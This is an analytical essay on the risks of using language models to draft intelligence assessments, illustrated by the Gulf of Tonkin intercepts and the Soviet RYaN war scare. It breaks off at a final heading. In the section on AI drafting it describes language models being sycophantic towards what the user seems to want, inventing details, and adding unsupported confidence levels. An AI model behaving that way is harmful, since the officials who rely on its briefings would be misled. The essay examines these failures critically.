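# AI-generated intelligence assessments and the history of analytic failure

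## How raw reports become a briefing, and what language models do along the way

Intelligence analysts turn secret and public information into judgments that officials can use. Agencies collect far more than any official could read, and much of it is partial, second-hand or false. Analysts compare the pieces, decide what they believe and write an assessment. Agencies now give some of this work to language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce new text on request. The CIA has produced its first AI-written report. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity chief of the US National Security Agency, who expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster".

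The warning process can fail in several ways. Collection fails when the agencies never obtain the facts. Leaders fail when they receive a sound assessment in time and don't act on it. Analysis fails when the agencies hold information that would support a better judgment, but someone misjudges it, drops the doubts attached to it or holds it back. Language models that search, summarize and draft are taking over analytic steps, so the relevant history is that of analytic failure.

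Sound analysis can still produce a wrong forecast, since an event with a 30 percent chance will sometimes happen. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) separates three tests: whether a product met the written standards, whether its judgments were accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision maker. He describes a 1951 review in which Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee checked 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions. It scored 25 as correct, three as wrong and eight as too early to call. All three errors concerned China, and the committee blamed both collection and analysis, citing a shortage of intercepts and its own poor grasp of how the Chinese leaders thought.

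The historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) gave the field its usual terms for this problem, "signals" and "noise". Signals are the pieces of information that point to what is coming, and noise is the mass of information that points elsewhere. In 1941, the noise pointed to a Japanese move south or into Siberia. The signals of the attack on Hawaii were scattered among several agencies, where bureaucracy and secrecy delayed or blocked them, and nobody at the center put them together.

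### One report, from the port to the president

In an invented case, a shipping clerk in a foreign port meets a CIA case officer, whose job is to recruit and question secret informants. The clerk tells her that his cousin, a crane operator, unloaded twelve long crates from a freighter on the night of March 3, and that the cousin thought they held missiles. The clerk saw nothing himself, and the CIA pays him for each meeting.

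The case officer writes a raw report, a single piece of collected intelligence that no one has yet weighed against other evidence. She adds the date, the place and a note on how the clerk got his information. She leaves out most of the conversation, including the clerk's first answer, which was "ten or twelve". Every later reader depends on her English version of what he said. Reviewers at her agency then decide whether analysts should get the report. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) trace this path and find that people discard material at every stage. They argue that some loss is unavoidable and that the concern is "biased attrition", filtering that systematically favors some kinds of information over others.

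Identifying the clerk could get him killed, so the reviewers replace his name and job with a source description such as "a source with indirect access and a mostly reliable record". A US Army manual adds a code, with a letter from A to F for the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the information. The clerk's story might be rated C3, meaning that the source is fairly reliable and the claim is possibly true. The description and the code are both caveats, statements attached to a report or judgment that indicate how far a reader can trust it. They are so compressed that an analyst who reads "C3" cannot tell whether the doubt concerns the clerk's honesty, his pay or his cousin's eyesight. *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (Butler, 2004), the report of a British inquiry, puts checking the chain of transmission before any study of a report's content, starting with whether the informant "has been properly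 quoted".

Friedman and Zeckhauser also criticize the code because its letter and number both measure only probable accuracy. Under the manual, officers should mark down a report that contradicts other information, although a surprising report can be the one that matters most. In 1941 the US ambassador in Tokyo passed on a warning from his Peruvian colleague that Japan planned to attack Hawaii. The Navy traced the story to the Peruvian's chef and discarded it. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that nobody should have based a strategic warning on the chef, but they object that the code has no place to record how much a report would matter if it were true.

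The report next reaches an all-source analyst, who can combine intercepts, satellite images and agents' accounts. She finds an image of long crates on the quay. This is corroboration, which means support for a claim from an independent second source, but it only confirms that there are crates, not that they contain missiles. She also finds a report from an allied service that missiles have arrived. If the ally heard this from the same crane operator, this is circular reporting, in which one claim arrives through several channels and looks like independent confirmation. She may be unable to find out, because the ally hides its sources too.

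She might then apply a structured technique, a fixed procedure such as scoring each item of evidence against several hypotheses (missiles, drilling pipe, a decoy). She writes a finished assessment, a judgment drawn from several raw reports and meant for officials. In the United States it has to meet analytic standards, written rules on sourcing, uncertainty, alternatives and argument. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires her to keep reported information apart from her assumptions and her judgments. Here the reported information is that the cousin unloaded crates, the assumption is that the freighter carried no other cargo of that length, and the judgment is that the country now has missiles. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* also encourages a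 source summary statement, a short account of the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together. This statement is where a reader is most likely to learn that most of the case depends on one man.

If the question is serious enough, the assessment feeds into a National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' most formal joint assessment. Representatives of the agencies argue over the wording, and the opening summary, called the key judgments, states what they agree on. The key judgments carry the authority of all the agencies but omit most of the reasoning, especially the discussion of alternatives. Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 379 declassified estimates written between 1964 and 1994 and found that 200 of them examined a single possibility without explaining any other. In the invented case, the drilling pipe explanation is cut.

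The President's Daily Brief has even less room. It is a short daily collection of intelligence articles for the president and a few senior officials. The CIA says the staff of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates it. John Negroponte, a former director, described most of the articles as a paragraph to a page long, according to Spyscape's *10 Spy Secrets of the President's Daily Brief*. The writer cuts the account of the evidence to make room for what the missiles could hit and what may happen next. Other readers may see even less of the evidence, because ODNI lets agencies alter or remove the sourcing in copies prepared at a lower classification and requires them to remove it from anything they publish.

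The spoken briefing comes last. Linda Weissgold, who briefed President George W. Bush six days a week, said on a CIA podcast in 2023 that a briefer represents the analysts' expertise, answers the first round of questions and carries feedback back to them. Bush routinely asked her why agencies with the same information disagreed, and the answer was usually that they gave different weight to particular sources or precedents. A spoken briefing can therefore restore information lost from the written one if the official asks for it.

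Nobody in this chain needs to lie for the clerk's story to change as follows:

| Stage | Wording that reaches the next reader |
|---|---|
| Raw report | The source's cousin unloaded twelve long crates on March 3 and believed they held missiles. |
| Finished assessment | Country A probably received missiles in March. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on one second-hand account and an image of crates. |
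| Key judgment | Country A probably received about a dozen missiles in March. |
| One-page article | Country A's new missiles, which probably arrived in March, could reach US bases. |
| Spoken briefing | They have the missiles, and the missiles can reach our bases. |

### Probability and confidence

The finished assessment in the table expresses two kinds of doubt. "Probably" is estimative language, which describes how likely a judgment is to be true. "Low confidence" is a confidence level, which describes how good the evidence behind the judgment is. ODNI assigns the estimative terms percentage ranges: "almost no chance" means 1 to 5 percent, "very unlikely" 5 to 20, "unlikely" 20 to 45, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55, "likely" or "probable" 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99.

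A single scale cannot express both how likely something is and how confident the analyst is in that estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that an analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a one in two chance of landing heads, because more information would hardly change the figure. She might also put the chance that a set of crates holds missiles at one in two because she has almost no evidence, and a single good photograph could then move her estimate close to zero or to certainty. An official who knows how confident she is can decide whether to act now or wait for more evidence.

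Analysts have not always kept confidence separate from likelihood. The 2007 US estimate on Iran's nuclear program explained the difference in its front matter, but its key judgments then used "confidence" 19 times to convey how probable something was. It also called Iran "unlikely" to be able to enrich enough uranium for a weapon by 2013. Friedman and Zeckhauser read that wording as consistent with either a 10 percent or a 40 percent chance, based on either strong or weak evidence. ODNI now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

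Despite the rule, NIU (2024), a National Intelligence University paper that the government released five years after its information cut-off, found that agencies still disagreed on the criteria for each confidence level and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". The paper also doubts that anyone can fully separate likelihood from confidence. It considers it nonsensical to write that an invasion is almost certain and add that confidence in this judgment is low. That seems right, and it is consistent with the coin example, because thin evidence is compatible with an even chance but cannot justify near certainty about an invasion.

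### The same work done by a language model

Suppose an analyst asks an AI system what the agencies know about the missile shipment to Country A. The system begins with retrieval, in which it searches a document store and passes selected passages to a language model. A common design splits every document into passages of a few hundred words and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It converts the question the same way, ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's, and gives the model the top ten or twenty. Many systems add a keyword search, and newer ones let the model run further searches once it has the first results.

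This ranking measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not how reliable it is. The clerk's claim may rank high while the description of him, split off into a separate passage, does not. A customs record of drilling pipe may rank low because it doesn't contain the word "missile". The allied report and a couple of old summaries will rank high because they repeat the question's words, so one crane operator's story fills four of the ten places. A human analyst can make each of these mistakes, but she would at least remember setting the customs record aside. The user of the AI system usually has no list of the passages that were narrowly excluded.

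To draft the briefing, the system joins the passages and the request into one long text. The model extends this text by a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from probabilities that it computes from everything before. Training makes the result a good summary most of the time, but the procedure does not guarantee that every sentence matches a passage. "Believed they held missiles" in a source can become "carried missiles" in the draft. The draft may also name the freighter when no passage does. This would be a hallucination, a statement written as fact that the sources do not support. The wording of the request can also affect the draft, because the analyst asked about a *missile* shipment and language models tend to shift their answers towards what the user seems to believe or want, which is called sycophancy. The model can also produce the word "likely" because assessments usually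 contain it, without having weighed the evidence and put the odds between 55 and 80 percent.

The model may then be asked, in a second request, to turn the first draft into a single page in the format of a daily brief. If the system supplies only that draft, the model doesn't have the original passages and cannot restore a caveat that the draft lost. It can also drop more caveats, since they are easy to cut for length. If the format has a field for a confidence level, the model may add "moderate confidence" even though nothing in the draft supports any level.

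Errors of this kind are hard to spot because a language model writes unsupported sentences in the same even prose as supported ones. A human drafter who does not know something often leaves a gap, an awkward sentence or a note to a colleague. Readers also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. Linking each sentence to a passage helps readers who open the links, but a link establishes only that the passage exists. A second model that compares the draft with the retrieved passages may well catch the invented ship's name, but it cannot detect that the customs record is missing, because that record was never retrieved.

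Weissgold objected on the CIA podcast in 2023 that she could not brief a president on a conclusion she was unable to explain. She said he should not accept it if all she could offer was that "the black box just told me so". Current models will give reasons for a draft on request, but those reasons are also generated text and may not describe how the model produced the draft. When people write the assessment, a briefer with a hard question can call the analyst, who can send a query to the case officer who met the clerk. To answer the same question about an AI draft, somebody has to search the raw reports again.

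## The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964: intercepts left out of the summary

That search of the raw reports came 37 years late for the Gulf of Tonkin. Robert Hanyok was a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. He reviewed the agency's reports on a naval battle that President Lyndon Johnson had used to justify bombing North Vietnam in August 1964. His *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, which appeared in a classified NSA journal in 2001, concluded that the battle never took place and that most of the relevant intercepts had indicated this from the start. Senior NSA officials tried to block the study's release, according to the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005). The agency released it in late 2005, after a researcher requested it and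 *The New York Times* reported the resistance.

### From August 2 to August 7

Two US programs overlapped off the North Vietnamese coast that summer. In one, Navy destroyers carried a van full of radio receivers along the coast to collect signals. In the other, South Vietnamese commandos raided coastal targets on missions Americans planned. Commandos shelled two islands on the night of July 30, and the destroyer USS *Maddox* began its patrol nearby the next morning. NSA saw that the North Vietnamese might connect the two. On August 2 it warned commanders in the region but left the *Maddox* off the address list.

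That afternoon three North Vietnamese torpedo boats chased the *Maddox*. The destroyer fired first, with three warning rounds, a fact the Johnson administration never disclosed. Its guns and carrier aircraft drove the boats off, and the *Maddox* was left with one bullet hole. American listening stations had closely followed the North Vietnamese preparations, including how they tracked the destroyer and what orders they sent from shore. The stations also picked up an order to call off the attack, which suggested that Hanoi had lost control of its boats. Johnson sent a protest note and did not retaliate.

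On August 4 a Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, urgently warned of a possible naval operation against the patrol that night. Captain John Herrick, who now had a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, took the warning for an intercepted plan of attack. From about 9:40 p.m. his ships fired at radar echoes for nearly two hours and dodged more than two dozen supposed torpedoes. The officers later realized that the torpedo noises came from the ships' own propellers and rudders. James Stockdale, a Navy pilot overhead, saw no boats and no wakes. Within an hour of the last shots, Herrick reported that the action "leaves many doubts".

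Washington was twelve hours behind the Gulf of Tonkin, and Johnson had approved an air strike by 2 p.m. Eastern Standard Time, before Herrick's doubts reached the Pentagon. *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (Hanyok, 2006) describes how Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, then discussed whether there had been any attack. McNamara wanted a definite answer before the planes took off. The answer came from an NSA translation, issued at 2:33 p.m., in which the North Vietnamese appeared to report that they had "sacrificed two ships". Sharp told the Pentagon that the translation "pins it down better than anything so far". US aircraft bombed North Vietnam on August 5. Two days later Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, by 416 votes to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate, which allowed Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia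 without a declaration of war.

### What the intercepts contained

The Phu Bai alert was an interpretation. The station had caught only the first part of a message about refueling a torpedo boat, T-333, so that it could operate with a patrol boat, T-146. The text named no target. The Marines translated the phrase *hanh quan* as "military operations", but it can also mean a long march or movement, which for a boat would be a voyage. A Navy station at San Miguel in the Philippines translated the same message, titled it a report on replenishing a vessel and gave it a lower priority. That version went out two hours after the destroyers stopped firing.

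By then, Phu Bai had cast doubt on its own alert. At 9:40 p.m. local time, almost exactly when Herrick gave the order to fire, the station reported that a tug was towing T-333 and another torpedo boat damaged on August 2. According to Hanyok, none of the boats in the alert did anything but salvage work that night.

The translation that persuaded Sharp had worse problems, because NSA had apparently combined two messages. In San Miguel's version of the first, the North Vietnamese had "shot at" two enemy planes and "sacrificed two comrades". In the second, sent a few minutes later under its own serial number, people had seen aircraft fall into the sea and thought an enemy ship might be damaged. Hanyok thinks the first message was about the August 2 fight and its casualties, and the second came from watchers on or near the coast who saw American flares and gunfire on August 4. In NSA's combined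 text, "shot at" became "shot down" and "comrades" became "ships". The Vietnamese words for comrade and boat, *dong chi* and *tau*, look nothing alike. The original Vietnamese text has disappeared from the archive, so nobody can check how the change happened.

The timing should have raised doubts too. The sender logged the first message at 10:42 p.m., about an hour after the Americans opened fire. Before that, someone had to write the report, encipher it by hand and pass it to the station that sent it on. The writer must have composed it at about the time the shooting began, too early to count the losses. NSA's analysts were unsure which battle it described. They chose that evening's, by what Hanyok calls a mental "coin toss", because the message was intercepted then. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff then listed five pieces of evidence for the attack, two of which came from this one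 translation.

Hanyok gives most weight to the signals missing from the August 4 intercepts. On August 2, the listening stations had picked up tracking reports, orders from shore and relays between boats. On the night of August 4, they picked up no attack order and no radar from the supposed attackers. The last accurate position the North Vietnamese had broadcast for the destroyers was hours old when the firing began.

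### How NSA built its summaries

NSA issued five summary and situation reports in the days after the incident, and in October it compiled a longer chronology. Hanyok identified 59 intelligence reports from August 3 to 6 that bore on the supposed second attack. The chronology used only the six that could suggest an aggressive plan. The 53 it left out included the towing reports and an instruction for the tug to avoid the American patrol.

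The August summaries also contained fragments that NSA had taken out of context, without the references to source reports that its own rules required. Hanyok had to hunt for the originals:

| Claim in NSA's reports | What Hanyok found |
|---|---|
| The North Vietnamese had "sacrificed two ships". | San Miguel had translated "two comrades", probably the casualties of August 2. |
| Two aircraft, described as bombers, had shadowed the destroyers on August 3. | A North Vietnamese merchant ship had reported two propeller planes coming to look at it. They were probably American. |
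| "Khoai had met the enemy." | The message was an instruction for a future clash: "When you meet the enemy T333 must mobilize." |
| The North Vietnamese wanted to keep the situation of their torpedo boats quiet. | He could not find any intercept behind this claim. |

NSA admitted in its first summary that the boats named in the alert had probably not taken part, and suggested that others had come from a base at Quang Khe. Hanyok calculated that these boats would have had to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour, 58 percent above their top speed, and the boats known to be based there carried no torpedoes. McNamara found the third summary inadequate for his purposes. NSA then asked the listening team on the *Maddox* for any intercept that "provides proof" of the attack, and within five hours the team answered that it had none. The October chronology still presented the attack as real.

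The 10 percent figure describes the chronology, not the share of the evidence that reached officials. The chronology went to only ten recipients, all of them inside the signals intelligence community. In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), a rebuttal of Hanyok, the agency's policy director Louis Giles writes that all the underlying reports went to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and other customers. But a busy official was far more likely to read a summary than to piece together dozens of separate messages. No exact figure can be given for the share of the evidence that reached officials on August 4 itself. Some translations did not exist until days later, because NSA asked its stations for all their intercepts only after the air strikes. NSA later drew on the chronology when Senate committees asked about the incident in 1968 and 1975.

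Better references would have exposed the errors in the table, but they would not have fixed the selective choice of intercepts. An analyst could have written this summary from genuine intercepts: "On August 2, torpedo boats attacked the *Maddox*. On the afternoon of August 4, the North Vietnamese tracked both destroyers. That afternoon they discussed refueling a torpedo boat so that it could operate with a patrol boat. That night they reported enemy aircraft falling into the sea and an enemy ship perhaps damaged." Every sentence is accurate and has a source, but together they describe a battle on August 4 that never happened. A reader needs the omitted reports to learn that the torpedo boat was under tow and that the falling aircraft were probably flares. The absence of an attack order is even harder to include, because there is no intercept to cite for it.

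### Error, concealment and the wish to strike

Hanyok explains the failure in two stages. The first was honest error by a crisis team of perhaps fewer than ten people, who worked shifts of 12 to 16 hours and included linguists barely a year or two out of language school. But fatigue can't explain a chronology that NSA finished in October. He blames the later reports on a deliberate effort to make the intercepts "fit the claim" of an attack. He found no memo ordering this and does not think the White House demanded it. He thinks the NSA staff believed the Navy's account and explained away whatever contradicted it.

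Giles accepts that there was no second attack but denies that anyone skewed the evidence. He argues that analysts were in no position to overrule eyewitnesses and that NSA passed on its uncertainty even about single words. Johnson does recall in his memoirs that experts told him "two comrades" could mean two boats or two men. Hanyok replies that the Vietnamese word has no such double meaning. So the doubt reached the president, but with a mistaken explanation that made the evidence for an attack look stronger than it was.

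The intercepts probably did not create the wish to strike, but they removed the doubt that was delaying a strike. Without them, the planes might well have stayed on their carriers that day. McNamara told senators in 1968 that he would have reached the same conclusion without the intercepts, but at the time he held back until Sharp was satisfied. Another view is that the intercepts mattered little because Johnson wanted a reason to act. A State Department official had drafted a similar resolution in June, Johnson faced a hawkish opponent in the November election, and he approved the strike about half an hour before NSA issued its translation. But he had not retaliated for the real attack of August 2. He also ordered no strike in September, when two more destroyers fired at radar contacts and again found no wreckage, although he then had the resolution in hand.

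### What an AI search would find

An AI system asked to summarize the traffic of August 4 could miss the towing report when searching or omit it when writing the summary. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the search step. A language model wrote the opposite of factual claims taken from existing test collections, then edited documents that supported each claim so that they supported its opposite. This produced 63,372 pairs of near-identical documents. The paper compared a keyword search with two systems that rank passages by numerical similarity, the common design described earlier.

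When an edit changed less than 2 percent of a document, the keyword search scored the original above its contradiction in 84 percent of pairs. The two similarity systems did so in 58 and 56 percent, close to chance. Such systems treat a report that a boat is ready to sail and a report that it is not as almost the same passage. The keyword search could tell them apart, but usually by ranking the contradiction lower, which would not have helped an analyst in 1964.

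When the collection held both versions, the top 20 documents covered a smaller share of the relevant claims. The drop averaged 14.5 percentage points for keyword search and 18 for the other two methods. Some drop was expected because the test nearly doubled the number of claims but the list stayed at 20 documents. The edits were also imperfect. In a sample of 120 pairs, one of two human reviewers judged that only 58 percent of the edited documents had stopped supporting the original claim.

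One remedy is to search for contradictions separately. The medical system in *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) searches 100 documents for support and 1,000 for contradiction, then filters the second set with 23 patterns of negative wording, such as "no evidence of". A second, wider search would have suited the Tonkin intercepts, but the filter would have missed the most important one, "The tug is towing T-333", because it contains no negative word. To see that it contradicts the alert, a reader has to know that a boat under tow is unlikely to attack a destroyer.

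A system can find the right passage and still fail to use it. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports results on 2,417 questions whose answers depend on several linked facts. The system retrieved the right passage but failed to extract the needed fact 598 times with keyword search and 725 times with similarity search.

### What a model omits or mistranslates

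Models have also been much better at noticing what has been added to a document than what has been removed. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which were missing. The best model averaged 71 percent on a score that penalizes both missed items and false alarms, and none scored above 40 percent on software changes. The three models tested on finding foreign lines inserted into poems scored about 99.5 percent. The paper suggests that a model's attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where text is missing, and marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores sharply. All these results are out of date, since the models are from early 2025 and current ones are far stronger. An AI agent today can also write a short program to compare two lists, which would have found the 53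 unused reports at once.

It would not have identified which of the 53 mattered. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for evaluating AI summaries of hospital records, checks whether a summary covers a given sentence and separately predicts whether a clinician would have included it. It learns to make that prediction from summaries that clinicians wrote. That is reasonable in a hospital with sound records, but a version trained on NSA's summaries from August 1964 would have learned to treat towing reports as unimportant.

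Researchers use the term "grounded omission" for a summary whose statements are all supported but which leaves out the main claims. *LOOMSUM* (2026) illustrates this and also shows a model connecting facts wrongly. The model found several of the right figures in a bank's annual report but linked a rise in revenue to low interest rates, which the report did not support. NSA's merged translation was the same type of error. Conflicting sources add another risk. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work in which models drifted towards a consensus that was not in the evidence. A model given "comrades" in San Miguel's translation and "ships" in the one from NSA headquarters might simply pick one.

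Translation can hide a conflict before summarizing begins. If a model translates *hanh quan* as "military operations", every later search and draft will rely on the Marines' reading. A model can list alternative meanings and mark missing words, but it usually does so only if the user asks. Performance in English is also a poor guide to performance in other languages. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that models covered different types of key fact fairly evenly in English but much less evenly in Chinese. That test used news and meetings, so it does not show how often a model would misread half of an enciphered naval message. An agency would have to measure that on its own intercepts before relying on the translations.

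### The questions to ask

A system that read every report on arrival could have helped most on the morning of August 4, Washington time. Phu Bai sent its towing report at 9:40 a.m. EST, twenty minutes before the Pentagon heard that the destroyers were under attack and more than four hours before Johnson approved the strike. San Miguel's version of the supposed attack order followed at 1:38 p.m. Software is better than a tired watch team at matching boat numbers across reports. It could also have flagged the early time on the "sacrificed" message, if it had the original reports and not just NSA's translation.

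A language model's answer would have depended as much on the wording of the request as on how well it read the intercepts. NSA asked the *Maddox* for proof of an attack, and a model given the same request would probably have returned the alert and the intercept about two sacrificed ships. It would have done better with a question such as "Where was each boat in the alert at 9:40 p.m.?" or "What did we hear during the attack on August 2 that we have not heard tonight?" The analyst could also have asked which reports the draft summary left out and whether any of them would change the conclusion.

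Giles objects that the lack of an intercepted attack order does not prove there was no attack, and he is right if the stations might have missed one. Hanyok therefore checked the intercept log from the *Maddox* and found no sign that the North Vietnamese had changed their frequencies, call signs or procedures that night. An AI system would need that log as well as the intercepts to tell whether the North Vietnamese were silent or the Americans had failed to hear them.

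## The Soviet RYaN programme, 1981 to 1984: a computer score fed by its own alarms

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, told its stations abroad to look for signs that the United States and NATO were preparing a surprise nuclear strike, and to keep reporting whether or not they found any. The order was similar to NSA's one-time request to the *Maddox* for proof of an attack, but it was permanent. The program's name, RYaN, comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". American documents often write VRYAN, adding a V for the Russian word for "surprise".

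The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. One of the Board's sources was Oleg Gordievsky, an officer at the KGB's London station who secretly worked for Britain. The government released the report in 2015 with many passages blacked out. The release followed a 12-year fight, according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* (2015).

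### What the stations had to look for

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first. He created an institute inside the KGB to run the search for signs of these preparations and gave it until November to write instructions for the stations. Its staff asked for more time but didn't get it. Some officers in the field later blamed the deadline for badly conceived instructions.

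In February 1983 the KGB sent a "permanent operational assignment" to London and its other stations in NATO countries. Moscow estimated that NATO would strike 7 to 10 days after making a preliminary decision. Stations had to report every two weeks even when they had nothing new, which the KGB had never demanded before. In principle this was a good rule, because a report that nothing has happened is the kind of evidence that NSA's summaries lacked in 1964.

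The lists of warning signs were long and odd. The historian Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) describes East German intelligence files whose warning signs included unusually full parking lots in Washington, officials abruptly leaving dinners, blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. According to the Board, the KGB also wanted to know about movements of gold, jewelry and rare paintings. In 1984 the KGB told its London station to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

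All of these things also happen in peacetime. Blood drives are a warning only if there are more of them than usual, so an officer who reports one needs to know the normal number. The London reports usually reached Moscow without that context.

### Reports that their authors doubted

None of the London political officers who worked on RYaN believed a surprise attack was near, and two of them told the station chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demands.

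In March 1984 the chief of the KGB's London station had an officer report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, a base in England. The station had taken the story from a British newspaper. The report reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format London had not used for more than three years. KGB field reports usually left out specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not tell that the secret cable repeated a newspaper story. A junior officer sent a second urgent message that month after listening to the BBC.

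The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. Moscow also sent London its own reading of a NATO document about better crisis communications, which it called a "significant sign" of preparations for an attack. The Board describes the result as a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which the leaders' fear produced more reports, which increased the fear.

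American agencies may have contributed without meaning to. The FBI told the Board that in some double-agent operations, US agencies had passed the Soviets material that could suggest plans for a preemptive attack.

### The computer model

RYaN also had a computer model, which the KGB developed in the mid-1970s and put into use in 1979. It compared Soviet and American power, on the theory that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. The model had 40,000 weighted elements. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labor, natural resources and currency reserves. The Board never saw the elements or their weights, but it understood that the designers had chosen factors they considered decisive in the Second World War.

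The model set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe against a US first strike |
| 45 | The reading by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received the results every month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. One sentence, whose opening the censors removed, refers to a preemptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of that point. But the Board found no sign that anyone had tied the model to military plans, and could not establish how much the Politburo relied on the model.

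A reading of 45 was less precise than it looked because it depended on thousands of human choices about weights. Overestimating Soviet power by 12.5 percent would have turned a true score of 40 into 45. The designers could not test the thresholds, since no country had ever launched a nuclear first strike against another nuclear power. By 1984 the score was 15 points below the level they considered safe, and no attack had come. The Board suspects that the model appealed to the Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

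It is less clear whether the stations' reports changed this score. The Board writes that even trivial reports entered RYaN's database, but it gives no example of one that changed the score. Miles found that the Soviet bloc's intelligence services did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. In 1983 and 1984, it was probably mainly the people who wrote and read the cables who kept the cycle going.

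### How a score can feed itself

The same cycle is easy to build into a score. Suppose a headquarters adds one point to an alarm score for each report it receives. (RYaN's own score worked the other way, with a lower number meaning more danger.) Every two weeks, its stations always send 16 reports about ordinary events. For every two points on the score, headquarters also sends out enough new questions to bring in one extra report next time.

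| Round | Ordinary reports | Extra reports prompted by the last score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| 5 | 16 | 15 | 31 |

The score almost doubles although nothing has changed in the outside world. If headquarters had set its alarm at 30, the alarm would go off in the fourth round. The score levels off at 32, where it prompts the 16 extra reports needed to keep it there. With *b* ordinary reports and *k* extra reports per point, the score settles at *b*/(1 − *k*), as long as *k* is below 1. With 16 ordinary reports, it settles at 64 if *k* is 0.75, but rises by 16 every round if *k* is 1.

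It is reasonable to ask for more information when worried, and the resulting reports may be true and important. The mistake is to treat the larger number of reports as evidence of more activity. If headquarters recorded which reports its own questions had prompted and left them out of the count, the score would be 16 in every round.

### Able Archer 83

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Headquarters staff exchanged messages about an imaginary war in which the Soviet Union had invaded Western Europe. According to NATO's account, which the blog Unredacted published in *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013), the second round of simulated nuclear strikes took place on the morning of November 11. The 1983 exercise tested new release procedures and took the imaginary forces through every stage of alert. The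 Board also heard that some US aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

The Soviet reaction was larger than in earlier years. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. From November 4 to 10 the Soviets suspended all military flights there except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. US intelligence did not learn the full extent of the alert until two weeks after the exercise.

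Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw part of the Soviet alert as it happened and advised against raising American readiness in response. A US alert would have given the KGB's stations real military preparations to report. The Board thought the officers had made the right decision, but on instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet behavior might mean.

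### The US estimate of 1984

The US agencies first addressed the question in a Special National Intelligence Estimate in May 1984. They believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They explained the Soviet talk of war as propaganda, meant partly to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in Europe, and attributed the KGB's orders to the same propaganda spreading through the Soviet bureaucracy. That is a weak explanation for secret instructions, which could hardly influence the Western public.

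The estimate relied heavily on the fact that the Soviet forces as a whole had not gone on alert. The Board objected that it failed to mention that the United States had not seen such an alert since the Second World War. Analysts had also assumed that units they knew nothing about were not on alert. The missing attack order in the Gulf of Tonkin also raised the problem of how to interpret an absence of evidence.

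The analysts admitted that they knew little about how the Politburo made decisions and had not studied in detail how it viewed NATO exercises. Deep in the text, they called it "conceivable" that the Soviet fear was real. In June the CIA director sent President Reagan a memo with a more worrying list of Soviet preparations, which Reagan called "really scary". A second estimate in August nevertheless repeated the original judgment in almost the same words.

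The Board wanted estimates on such grave questions to weigh each explanation by its probability and by the harm that would follow if officials wrongly rejected it. If the United States wrongly assumed that Moscow was afraid, it might hold a quieter exercise than necessary, but if it wrongly dismissed the fear, its next exercise could set off the Soviet warning system. By that standard, even a one in five chance that the fear was real would have justified some caution.

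### How close was it?

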